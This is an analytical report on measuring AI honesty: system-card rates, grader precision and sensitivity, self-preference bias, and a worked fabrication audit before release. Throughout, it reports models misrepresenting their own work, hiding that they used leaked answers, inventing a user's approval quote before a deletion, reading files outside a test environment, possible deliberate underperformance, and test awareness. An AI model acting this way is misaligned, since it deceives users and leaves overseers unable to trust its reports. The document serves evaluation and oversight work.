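| Measure | Result | What counts | Cases | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its own work | 0.18% of training episodes | The final report clearly contradicts what the model did | Not given | One judge model for every model compared |
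| AA-Omniscience | Net score of 0.57 | Share of answers correct minus share incorrect | Public questions, number not given | Not named |
| MASK | Less honest than other recent Claude models | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | 904 | Not named |
| Leaked answers | 70.1% | Using a leaked solution without telling the user | Not given, but "small" | Not named |
| Behavioural audit | Average scores out of 10 | Several kinds of misleading behaviour | About 4,100 sessions | Claude Mythos 5 |

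All five results have error bars, but none is published with the grader's sensitivity, specificity or rate of agreement with people. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts for the assessment, but the card doesn't show how often they agreed with the graders.

### Lying about its own work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Anthropic used a classifier to flag attempts, called episodes, in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 on tasks that the earliest models in the comparison also trained on. On the same tasks, the rates were 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models.

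The 0.18% figure is probably an undercount. Anthropic built the classifier to have high precision, so it flags only clear-cut cases, and some of the doubtful cases it leaves unflagged will be lies. It should catch an agent that reports passing tests it never ran, but it might miss one that calls its work "thoroughly checked" after running two tests out of twenty.

False positives still matter, because even a tiny false-positive rate is large compared with 0.18%:

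| Honest episodes wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are false | True rate if the classifier catches 80% of lies | True rate if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.23% | 0.90% |
| 0.05% | 28% | 0.16% | 0.65% |
| 0.10% | 55% | 0.10% | 0.40% |

High precision was Anthropic's aim, but the card doesn't give the precision that the classifier achieved.

Measuring the precision of the flags would take little work. If people read 200 flagged episodes and confirmed 190, the precision would be 95%, with an interval from about 91% to 97%. Sensitivity is much harder to measure. If the true rate of lying were 0.5%, reading 1,000 random unflagged episodes would turn up only about three missed lies.

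The measured rate fell about threefold, from 0.59% to 0.18%, but the true change depends on the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.10% of honest episodes from both models and caught the same share of lies from each, the real improvement would be about sixfold. But newer models may mislead in subtler ways, which a classifier limited to clear-cut cases would miss more often. If it flagged no honest episodes but caught 50% of Opus 4.6's lies and only 15% of Mythos 5.1's, the two models would have lied at about the same rate.

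The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Opus 4.6's rate was 0.59% on the shared tasks but about 0.45% across all its training tasks. A similar classifier for misuse of passwords and other credentials flagged none of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a fixed set of older tasks, but 0.43% of them across its full training mix, which included newer tasks.

Training also differs from ordinary use. At the start of training, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about how its work would be graded in most of the long coding episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention a grader. Claude Opus 4.8 identified this reasoning, and its judgments can also contain errors. A model that writes its final report with a grader in mind may write a different report for a user.

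*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's guide to an earlier card, reports another test of whether a model describes its coding work honestly. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, about 140 times its 0.46% rate in training, and Fable 5 did so in 4.6%. This is a fourteenfold improvement, compared with threefold at most on the shared training tasks. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests use different situations and definitions.

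### Factual questions

On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic reports a net score that doesn't penalize declining to answer. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

A net score doesn't show how often a model makes things up. A model could score 0.57 by answering 57% of questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering 78.5% correctly and 21.5% incorrectly. On Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. Anthropic's card does include a chart with the breakdown. The two measures can also differ widely for a real model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch of Fable 5, the model came first on the test's overall index but 15th on avoiding hallucinations.

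Grader errors count double in a net score, because marking a correct answer as incorrect takes away one correct answer and adds one incorrect answer. For a model that gets 70% of questions right, a grader that wrongly rejects 2% of those answers lowers the net score by 0.028. Anthropic also sorts answers into three groups, while the original test has a fourth for partially correct answers. Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it classifies partially correct answers.

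Artificial Analysis lists a score of 67 for Fable 5.2. On the same scale, Mythos 5.1's 0.57 would be 57. However, Anthropic used only the public questions, so the ten-point gap does not reliably show how much the newer model improved.

### Pressure and leaked answers

On MASK, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The card attributes this to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Mythos 5.1 more readily wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt asked it to. Its private reasoning identified the claim as false but called the request "low-harm".

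That reasoning is useful evidence that the grader didn't misread these flagged examples, but it doesn't settle whether following such an instruction should count as lying.

With 904 prompts, a hypothetical honesty rate of 90% would have a sampling interval of about two percentage points either way. In the original MASK study, the grader's results differed from hand labels in 13.6% of cases, and Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for its own grader. Anthropic also doesn't explain in the card why it counts only 904 of the 1,000 examples in the public part of MASK. A model that was honest in 90% of the 904 could have a rate anywhere from 81% to 91% on all 1,000.

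Anthropic used public questions for both MASK and AA-Omniscience. It aims to keep its tests separate from its training data, but readers can't tell from results on public questions alone whether it succeeded. MASK has a private set of questions for checking this.

In the leaked-answer test, Anthropic gave the model coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same package, and checked whether the model mentioned in its final message where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. This rate was higher than for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, though not significantly, and lower than for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

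Anthropic charts the rate both over all tasks and over only the tasks where the model found the answer, but doesn't specify in the text which of these gives 70.1%. If a model found the leak in 80 of 100 tasks and kept quiet in 56 of those, its rate would be 56% over all tasks and 70% over the tasks where it found the leak. The rate's precision also depends on the sample size. With 50 tasks, a confidence interval around 70% would run from about 56% to 81%.

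Taking an answer from the files without mentioning it is an omission, which need not contradict anything the model wrote. This partly explains why the same card contains a rate of 70.1% for this behaviour and 0.18% for lying about its own work. Every task in the leaked-answer test also creates an opportunity for this omission, while most training episodes probably offer no comparable opportunity.

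### Audit scores

In the behavioural audit, an investigator model puts the tested model in a simulated situation, and another model scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Those related to honesty include deceiving users, misrepresenting the contents of files and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was "somewhat more honest" than earlier models on this audit, although it was less honest on MASK.

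The judge scores every transcript on every behaviour, including behaviours that are very unlikely to occur in it. For example, a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic says the absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

Suppose 5% of the scenarios give a model a chance to claim falsely that it finished a task, and that doing so adds four points to a transcript's score. If the model does it every time, its average rises by only 0.2 points. If the judge also scores a tenth of the other transcripts one point too high, the average rises by about another 0.1 points, half as much as from the real behaviour. This error cancels out in a comparison of two models only if the judge makes it equally often for both.

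Two investigator models each ran most of the audit's roughly 2,100 scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 sessions. Two sessions from the same scenario will tend to have similar results, so a confidence interval that treated all 4,100 as independent would be too narrow. Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether it allowed for this.

Other choices in the card also seem intended to keep results comparable. For the training rates, Anthropic had the same judge grade every model and separated out the tasks that the earliest models had also done. It makes only sparing use of real internal sessions to start audit scenarios, partly because transcripts written by one model are unnatural for another. The volume of transcripts must also matter, since the assessment generated tens of thousands and people could read only hundreds. These are good reasons to follow a trend with a fixed automatic grader,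 but a developer could still have people label a small sample for each new model.

### What the intervals and reliability checks cover

The intervals in the honesty results appear to cover only sampling error. Anthropic labels most of them simply as 95% intervals and describes no allowance for grader mistakes, which would require an estimate of the grader's error rate. A grader false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.18%, however many episodes Anthropic graded.

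The card's section on the reliability of the assessment mostly concerns whether a clever model could hide its intentions or abilities. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a game and claimed that one strategy won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's output described the model as inventing the experiment.

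Evidence like this could help separate lies from honest errors, which a transcript alone often can't do. But Anthropic applied the tool only to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it couldn't find lies that the monitoring had missed. Another Claude model interpreted the tool's output, and the card gives examples but no rate.

Anthropic also checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. A grader scored none of them above 1 out of 10. This result puts an upper limit on the true rate of deliberate underperformance only if the grader's sensitivity is known.

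Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluations missed several recent incidents that outside evaluators caught, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. The company lists seven possible blind spots of its audit, such as very long tasks and non-English conversations. All seven concern the situations the audit creates rather than mistakes by the judge, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

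Anthropic found some serious fabrications when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and invented a quotation from the user. Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), but a long task can involve many completions. If a task took 100 completions, each with a 0.01% risk, about 1% of such tasks would contain at least one case.

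As a further check, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 concluded that the draft was accurate, and the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. This tests whether Anthropic copied its results correctly and included everything important. It would not catch a rate that a grader got wrong, because the underlying data would contain the same wrong rate.

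### Claude as a grader of Claude

Anthropic tested whether Claude models favour their own family. It gave them transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had written each one. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude wrote them. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly.

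An average leniency of 0.1 points is small, but its effect on a rate depends on which transcripts receive it. If one transcript in ten gets a full point of leniency and all of them are just above the cut-off for a flag, a tenth of the flags disappear, and a measured rate of 2.0% falls to 1.8%. If the same leniency falls on transcripts far from the cut-off, the rate doesn't change.

This bias probably didn't affect the card's own audit, because the judge was Mythos 5, which came after Opus 4.7 and showed no clear bias. It would matter more if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to grade later models. Even then, leniency toward all Claude models equally would mostly cancel out in comparisons between them, but not in comparisons with a competitor's model.

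Using the same transcript under both conditions isolates the effect of the author's name, but it prevents the test from detecting leniency towards Claude's writing. If a grader finds Claude's style persuasive, it will be too lenient with a Claude transcript whichever author it is told about, and the two scores will not differ. All the transcripts showed bad behaviour, so the test doesn't measure false positives on clean ones. It also can't show whether either score was right, because there were no human labels.

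A small bias is weak evidence that a developer can safely grade its own models. The grader may also apply the developer's standard of what is acceptable, and so miss the same behaviour the developer misses. Using another company's grader does not fully solve the problem. In Fiedler's biology comparison, graders from two different model families wrongly rejected the same model's correct answers at about the same rate.

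### Mislabelled and ambiguous figures

Errors in published rates can come from mislabeled charts as well as from grading. A chart in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is labeled "Dishonesty rate" and puts Mythos Preview highest, at 80.0%. The title and context suggest that it shows the honesty rate, which would make the dishonesty rate 20%. A chart of hallucination rates in the same part of the card seems to have the same error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a personal summary of the card, presents the card's results for invented files and tools as the share of cases without a hallucination, 84.8% for Mythos Preview. On that interpretation, the hallucination rate is 15.2%.

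Developers sometimes correct their system cards after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected its description of another result. It therefore helps to record the date of the card's version when quoting a rate.

A correctly labelled figure can still be hard to interpret. In the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common this awareness is. The 43% excludes scores from 2 to 5, which cover weak evidence of awareness but also cases where the model recognised the test and no evidence linked that recognition to its behaviour. The share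 of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognised a test could therefore be well above 43%. The figure measures test awareness, not dishonesty, but readers need both rates to judge how far to trust the honesty results.

### Newer cards and other developers

The 5.2 card keeps the same broad approach. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card has sections on honesty, self-serving bias and reward hacking during training. It also adds a separate section on impossible tasks, which Anthropic had listed as a blind spot of the 5.1 audit. The awareness scores are also new, as the 5.1 card described examples of hidden test awareness without giving a percentage.

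Outside testing suggests caution about any single honesty figure for Fable 5.2. peralice found that it cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark built to tempt models. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. A model card could therefore show a large improvement or possibly none, depending on which kind of test it reported.

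Other developers' cards are often shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, described many tests without giving the results, and says Anthropic's card also did this in several places. A missing result is worse than an uncertain one for comparing developers, because a company that publishes an unflattering rate can look less honest than one that publishes nothing.

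OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. Using the GPT-5.5 results for Pro assumes that the extra computation doesn't change how often the model misleads users or how accurately the grader scores its answers.

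Longer system cards do not always give more information about grader error. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported the deception monitor's precision and recall, which let readers work out a range for the true rate. Anthropic could do the same for its 0.18% figure by publishing how many flagged episodes its staff read and how many they confirmed.

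## Auditing and reporting a rate before a deployment decision

Suppose a company will release a model only if it fabricates in no more than 4% of its answers. The company's grader has flagged 95 of 2,000 answers, or 4.75%. Before acting on that figure, the company can have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts on this model's answers. In the example below, people read 495 of the answers, and the estimated rate falls to 2.0%.

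### Fixing the definition and the limit

The company should write down what counts as a fabrication, and what rate it will accept, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it can turn a failure into a pass by narrowing the definition. Anthropic suggests writing test questions so that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. Two people can test a definition the same way, by separately applying it to about 30 practice answers. If they disagree on several, the definition needs rewording. The audit should exclude the practice answers, because a definition revised on them will fit them unusually well.

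The definition also has to match the claim the company wants to make. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a low fabrication rate on film trivia is poor evidence that a model can be trusted with legal citations.

The limit must be on the same scale as the rate. Many companies would probably choose a limit of 4% by looking at the raw rates of earlier models. If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a raw rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 1.1%. A company that corrected a new model's rate to 2.0% but left the limit at 4% would therefore approve a model that is worse than it meant to allow.

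A single limit on the overall rate can also miss a high fabrication rate in one subject. If legal questions make up 5% of traffic, and the model fabricates in 10% of its answers to them and 1.6% of its other answers, the overall rate is 2.0%. A random sample of 2,000 answers would include only about 100 legal ones, so a company that cares about legal answers should sample more of them and give them their own limit. It should then weight each subject by its share of traffic when calculating the overall rate.

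### Drawing and labelling the sample

The audited answers should be a random sample of what the model produces in its intended use. Before release, the company can replay prompts from existing traffic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends using several wordings of each request, because small changes can alter the results, and testing the whole system as well as the model. A model that will have web search in the product should therefore have it in the audit. People should read every answer for which the grader returned an unreadable verdict, since dropping these answers could bias the rate.

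At least two people should label each answer without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. Flagged and unflagged answers should be shuffled together, because people who know that an answer was flagged will look harder for problems. To judge dishonesty, the labellers also need the log of what the model did. peralice at first mistook Claude Fable 5.2's false descriptions of its own work for honest ones, and only a closer reading corrected the mistake.

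Another model's labels are a poor substitute for verified ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges whether its own conversations involve misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another automatic system, so the method's true sensitivity could be quite different. If the stronger classifier is right whenever it flags a conversation but finds only half of all misuse, the method's sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how much of the other half it finds. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

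When two labellers disagree, they can discuss the answer and label it again. If they still disagree, a third person can decide. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used a discussion stage when they asked safety researchers to compare research proposals. They found the discussion important for getting labels that other researchers would agree with, although estimated agreement was still only 77%. They also kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. That suits a benchmark but not an audit, because borderline answers are part of the rate. An auditor can instead calculate the rate twice, counting unresolved answers first as fabricated and then as clean. The original labels should stay on file, since they show how often the labellers disagreed before discussion.

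### What the flagged answers can't show

A quick audit would read only the 95 flagged answers. If people confirm 36 of them, the grader's precision is 36/95, or 38%, and the 2,000 answers contain at least 36 fabrications. But this doesn't show how many fabrications are among the other 1,905:

| Fabrications the grader missed | Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.05% |
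| 36 | 50% | 3.6% |
| 324 | 10% | 18% |

Every row has the same 95 flags and 38% precision, so someone has to read unflagged answers to find out which row is closest to the truth.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged answers

The company therefore has people read all 95 flagged answers and a random 400 of the 1,905 unflagged ones. They confirm 36 of the flags and find one fabrication among the 400. Each unflagged answer they read stands for 1,905/400, or about 4.8 answers, so the estimated number of misses is 4.8. The estimated rate is

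(36 + 1,905 × 1/400) / 2,000 = 40.8 / 2,000 = 2.0%

If the labels are right, only the number of missed fabrications is uncertain. One fabrication in 400 is compatible with a rate of about 0.04% to 1.4% among the unflagged answers, or roughly 1 to 27 misses. Adding the 36 confirmed flags gives 37 to 63 fabrications, so the interval for the fabrication rate in these 2,000 answers is about 1.8% to 3.1%.

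With a separate calibration sample of 300 clean and 100 fabricated answers, the interval was 0% to 4.4%. The grader wrongly flagged 9 of the 300 clean answers, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from 1.6% to 5.6%, or 31 to 110 false flags in the company's 2,000 answers. The upper figure is more than the total number of flags. In the audit, people read every flagged answer and counted 59 false flags, so there is no need to estimate a false-positive rate. The audit's labels also come from the same answers as the rate, so nobody has to assume that error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

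Reading every flagged answer also uses the labellers' time well. Most of the fabrications are in the flagged group, but a random sample of 495 of the 2,000 answers would include only about 24 flagged ones.

The interval of 1.8% to 3.1% describes only the 2,000 answers in the audit. Another 2,000 answers from the same model would contain a few more or fewer fabrications by chance. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly 1.5% to 3.3%. This wider interval is the one to use for a decision about future answers and for a fair comparison with 0% to 4.4%, which was also an interval for future answers. It still holds only if users keep asking similar questions.

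Labelling mistakes matter much more in the unflagged group, where each fabrication counts nearly five times. Wrongly marking 1% of clean answers as fabricated would add about four misses among the 400 and raise the estimated rate from 2.0% to 3.0%. It is worth having a second person check every fabrication reported in that group.

The company can narrow the interval by reading more unflagged answers. If it found three fabrications in 1,200 of them, the interval's upper end for the 2,000 answers would fall from 3.1% to about 2.5%.

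The audit also gives the grader's error rates for this model. Its specificity is close to 97%, based on 59 false flags among about 1,959 clean answers. Its sensitivity is about 88%, but the interval runs from 57% to 97% because the estimate depends on a single missed fabrication. The company shouldn't reuse these figures for another model or subject, because error rates may not transfer, as in Fiedler's biology comparison.

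The labellers in the study by Fan and colleagues took about five minutes per claim. At that speed, 495 items would take each person around 41 hours, and long answers would take longer. A new audit is needed when the model, its tools or the mix of prompts changes. If only the grader changes, the true rate stays the same, and the old labels still help to estimate the new grader's errors. The new grader will flag some answers that nobody has read, so people have to label those as well.

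### Related prompts and repeated runs

The intervals above treat the 2,000 answers as independent. They are too narrow if many answers come from the same prompt or from several questions about one document. A model that invents a citation once may well invent it again when asked the same thing.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group of related questions as a unit. On some popular tests, these were more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. When all the groups are the same size, the variance is larger by a factor of

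1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same group. Suppose the 2,000 answers came from 200 prompts, each run ten times, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the 2,000 answers are worth only about 364 independent ones. Even with a perfect grader, a rate of 2.0% would have an interval of about 0.6% to 3.4%, instead of 1.4% to 2.6%.

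Running the same 200 prompts more often would hardly help, because no number of runs could be worth more than 400 independent answers (200/0.5). New prompts are a better use of the budget, unless the company wants to know how consistently the model answers a particular question. If groups differ in size, a simple alternative is to recalculate the rate many times on random selections of whole groups and see how much it varies.

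Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Suppose model A fabricates on 40 of 2,000 prompts and model B on 60, including 30 prompts on which both fabricate. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference is 1 percentage point, with an interval of about 0 to 2 points. The paired interval is about 0.4 to 1.6 points, because the 30 shared prompts no longer add noise. Pairing doesn't correct for a grader that is more accurate on one model than the other.

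### When an audit finds no fabrications

Suppose people read 300 random answers and find no fabrications. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. A better method is to find the true rate at which a sample this size would have only a 5% chance of containing no fabrications. At a true rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. When a sample contains no fabrications, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no fabrications.

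If a grader checked the 300 answers instead of people, the 1% is a limit on the rate of flags. Dividing it by the grader's sensitivity gives the limit on the true rate:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 88% | 1.1% |
| 57% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 5.0% |

The second row uses the sensitivity estimate from the audit above, and the third uses the lower end of its interval. The lower end is safer because one missed fabrication is little evidence about sensitivity. Without any estimate of sensitivity, a zero from a grader puts no useful upper limit on the fabrication rate, as the order-taking agent in Singapore showed. A zero is also weaker evidence when the prompts are related. If the 300 answers came from 30 prompts and the model always behaved the same way on a given prompt, the upper limit would be about 10%.

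### Applying a 4% limit

The company's 95 flags could have led to three different reports. The first gives the raw rate. The other two correct it with a separate calibration sample containing either 300 or 3,000 clean answers. The decision also depends on how the company applies its limit:

| Report | Rate and 95% interval | Release if the estimate is below 4% | Release only if the whole interval is below 4% | Delay only if the whole interval is above 4% |
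|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.75% (3.8% to 5.7%) | Delay | Delay | Release |
| Corrected, 300 clean labels | 2.0% (0% to 4.4%) | Release | Delay | Release |
| Corrected, 3,000 clean labels | 2.0% (0.7% to 3.3%) | Release | Release | Release |

Every row uses the same model and the same 2,000 answers. The first rule ignores uncertainty, so it treats 300 labels and 3,000 labels alike. Under the second rule, a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pay for more labels.

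The third rule has the opposite effect, because a company that labels fewer answers gets a wider interval and is less likely to have to delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can systematically neglect some risks if they require too much evidence before regulating.

The second rule can still hold back a good model. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the corrected estimates are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the true rate is above 4% is about 5% with 300 clean labels and 0.1% with 3,000. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

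chance that the rate is too high < cost of wrong delay / (cost of wrong delay + cost of wrong release)

If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong delay, the right-hand side is 1/11, or 9%, and the company should release the model with either 300 or 3,000 labels. If a wrong release is fifty times as bad, the right-hand side is 2%, and the company should release with 3,000 labels but not with 300. Someone who used the raw rate without correcting it would put the chance at about 94% and delay in both cases.

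The company can usually take a third option and label more answers before deciding. The audit of flagged and unflagged answers used 495 labels and gave an interval of 1.5% to 3.3% for future answers, which passes all three rules. If the labeling takes a week, the company has to weigh a week's delay against deciding on worse evidence.

In practice, a model that fabricates in 4.1% of answers does almost the same harm as one at 3.9%, and an invented drug dose is far worse than an invented film date. The decision also depends on what people would use instead. If the current model fabricates in 6% of answers, the new one in 2%, and users receive a million answers a week, delaying for four weeks would mean about 160,000 additional fabricated answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering this kind of marginal risk, though it notes that absolute risk matters more in some cases. If a company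 has no model in use yet, the alternative may be a person who makes fewer mistakes than the new model.

### Published guidance on graders

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of a model's propensity to cause harm. This includes harm the user didn't intend, such as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug and gets a wrong answer, so the recommendations apply to dangerous fabrications.

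Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant programme, is more specific about graders. It asks researchers to compare graders with human experts, report how often they agree, and read some transcripts by hand. It lists missing human validation and letting a model grade itself or a related model as common faults. Anthropic's own honesty results for Mythos 5.1 don't meet this standard, because they don't include how often the graders agreed with people, and a closely related model, Mythos 5, graded the behavioural audit.

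An agreement rate also isn't enough when fabrication is rare. In the worked audit, a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with people more often than the real one did. Reporting false flags and misses separately would avoid this problem without requiring more labels.

Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 separate items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. With 1,000 items, a measured rate of 2% has a sampling interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. With 100 items, the interval is about 0.6% to 7%, which is too wide to check a 4% limit. An older page of Anthropic's developer documentation recommends more questions with automatic grading over fewer with careful human grading. This is sensible for developers trying out prompts and looking for large changes, but it is bad advice for estimating a low rate because additional questions don't reduce the grader's bias.

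OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports describe the claim being tested, the exact system, the computing budget and the checks on validity. Those checks include looking for wrong reference answers, unfair scoring and signs that the model recognised the test. It also recommends stating how many samples were affected by refusals. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the test.

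OpenAI doesn't ask for a grader's error rates. A footnote also leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about misalignment or a model's propensities, which include dishonesty.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the audit described here. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. But this guidance, too, excludes tests of propensity.

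| Guidance | Checking the grader | What to report | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, wellbeing guidance | Compare with expert labels and read some transcripts | Agreement with experts | Effects on users' wellbeing |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Compare with people on a representative sample | Changes to the test and their effects | Mostly capabilities |
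| OpenAI | Look for unfair scoring and wrong reference answers | Claim, system, budget and validity checks | Capabilities and safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum | No advice on grader accuracy | Some prompts and data, with the rest kept private | Safety tests in general |

The Forum's advice on disclosure would work well for an audit. A developer could publish half of the labelled answers with the grader's verdicts, so outsiders could check the labels, and keep the other half private so later models can't train on it.

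### Outside evaluators and legal requirements

An outside evaluator could run the same audit, but would need all 2,000 answers with the grader's verdicts, the grading instructions, and enough time to read. If a developer hands over only the 95 flagged answers, the evaluator can confirm 36 of them but cannot tell what the grader missed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

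Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also points out that access alone doesn't make an evaluation useful. An evaluator who can open every file but reads only what the grader flagged can't estimate how much the grader missed.

Two reviews by METR show how much the terms of access can differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive other private data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's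 July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review audited a fabrication rate, but the same terms would matter in an audit that did.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and set out conditions for evaluators, including expertise and holding no shares in the company they evaluate. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about both the science and the field's independence. Publishing the labelled answers would ease the doubts about independence, because readers could check some of the evaluator's work themselves.

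The disclosure and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois AI laws don't set a minimum sensitivity or specificity for a grader. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

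Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't set an accuracy standard. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These standards could still cover measurement. The government also has a framework for evaluating frontier models before release, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) notes that most of it remains unknown to the public.

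The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A grader whose false flags outnumber its correct ones should raise doubts about an evaluation's internal validity.

An audit requirement can achieve little if it is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a New York City law on hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law that required an audit of fabrication rates but let the auditor read only flagged answers would have a similar weakness.

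### A model reporting statement

The company in the example could report its result as follows. The details that don't appear in the worked audit are invented.

> We estimate that 2.0% of the assistant's answers contain at least one fabricated claim (95% interval for future answers of the same kind: 1.5% to 3.3%). We count a claim as fabricated if the assistant presents it as fact and our labellers find no support for it in the supplied documents or a web search. The estimate comes from 2,000 answers to different prompts, drawn at random from customer questions in November 2026. Our automatic grader flagged 95 of them (4.75%). Two labellers who could not see the grader's results read all 95 and a random 400 of the other 1,905. They confirmed 36 flags and found 1 fabrication that the grader had missed. They initially disagreed on 15 of the 495 answers. They settled 11 by discussion, and a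 third person settled the other 4. The grader wrongly flagged about 3% of clean answers and caught about 88% of fabrications (interval 57% to 97%). Before the audit, we decided to release the model only if the whole interval was below 4%. These results apply to version 3 of the assistant with web search turned on. We will repeat the audit if the assistant or the mix of questions changes, and recheck the grader if we replace it.

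A statement like this must contain:

- the definition of a fabrication, the unit and the denominator
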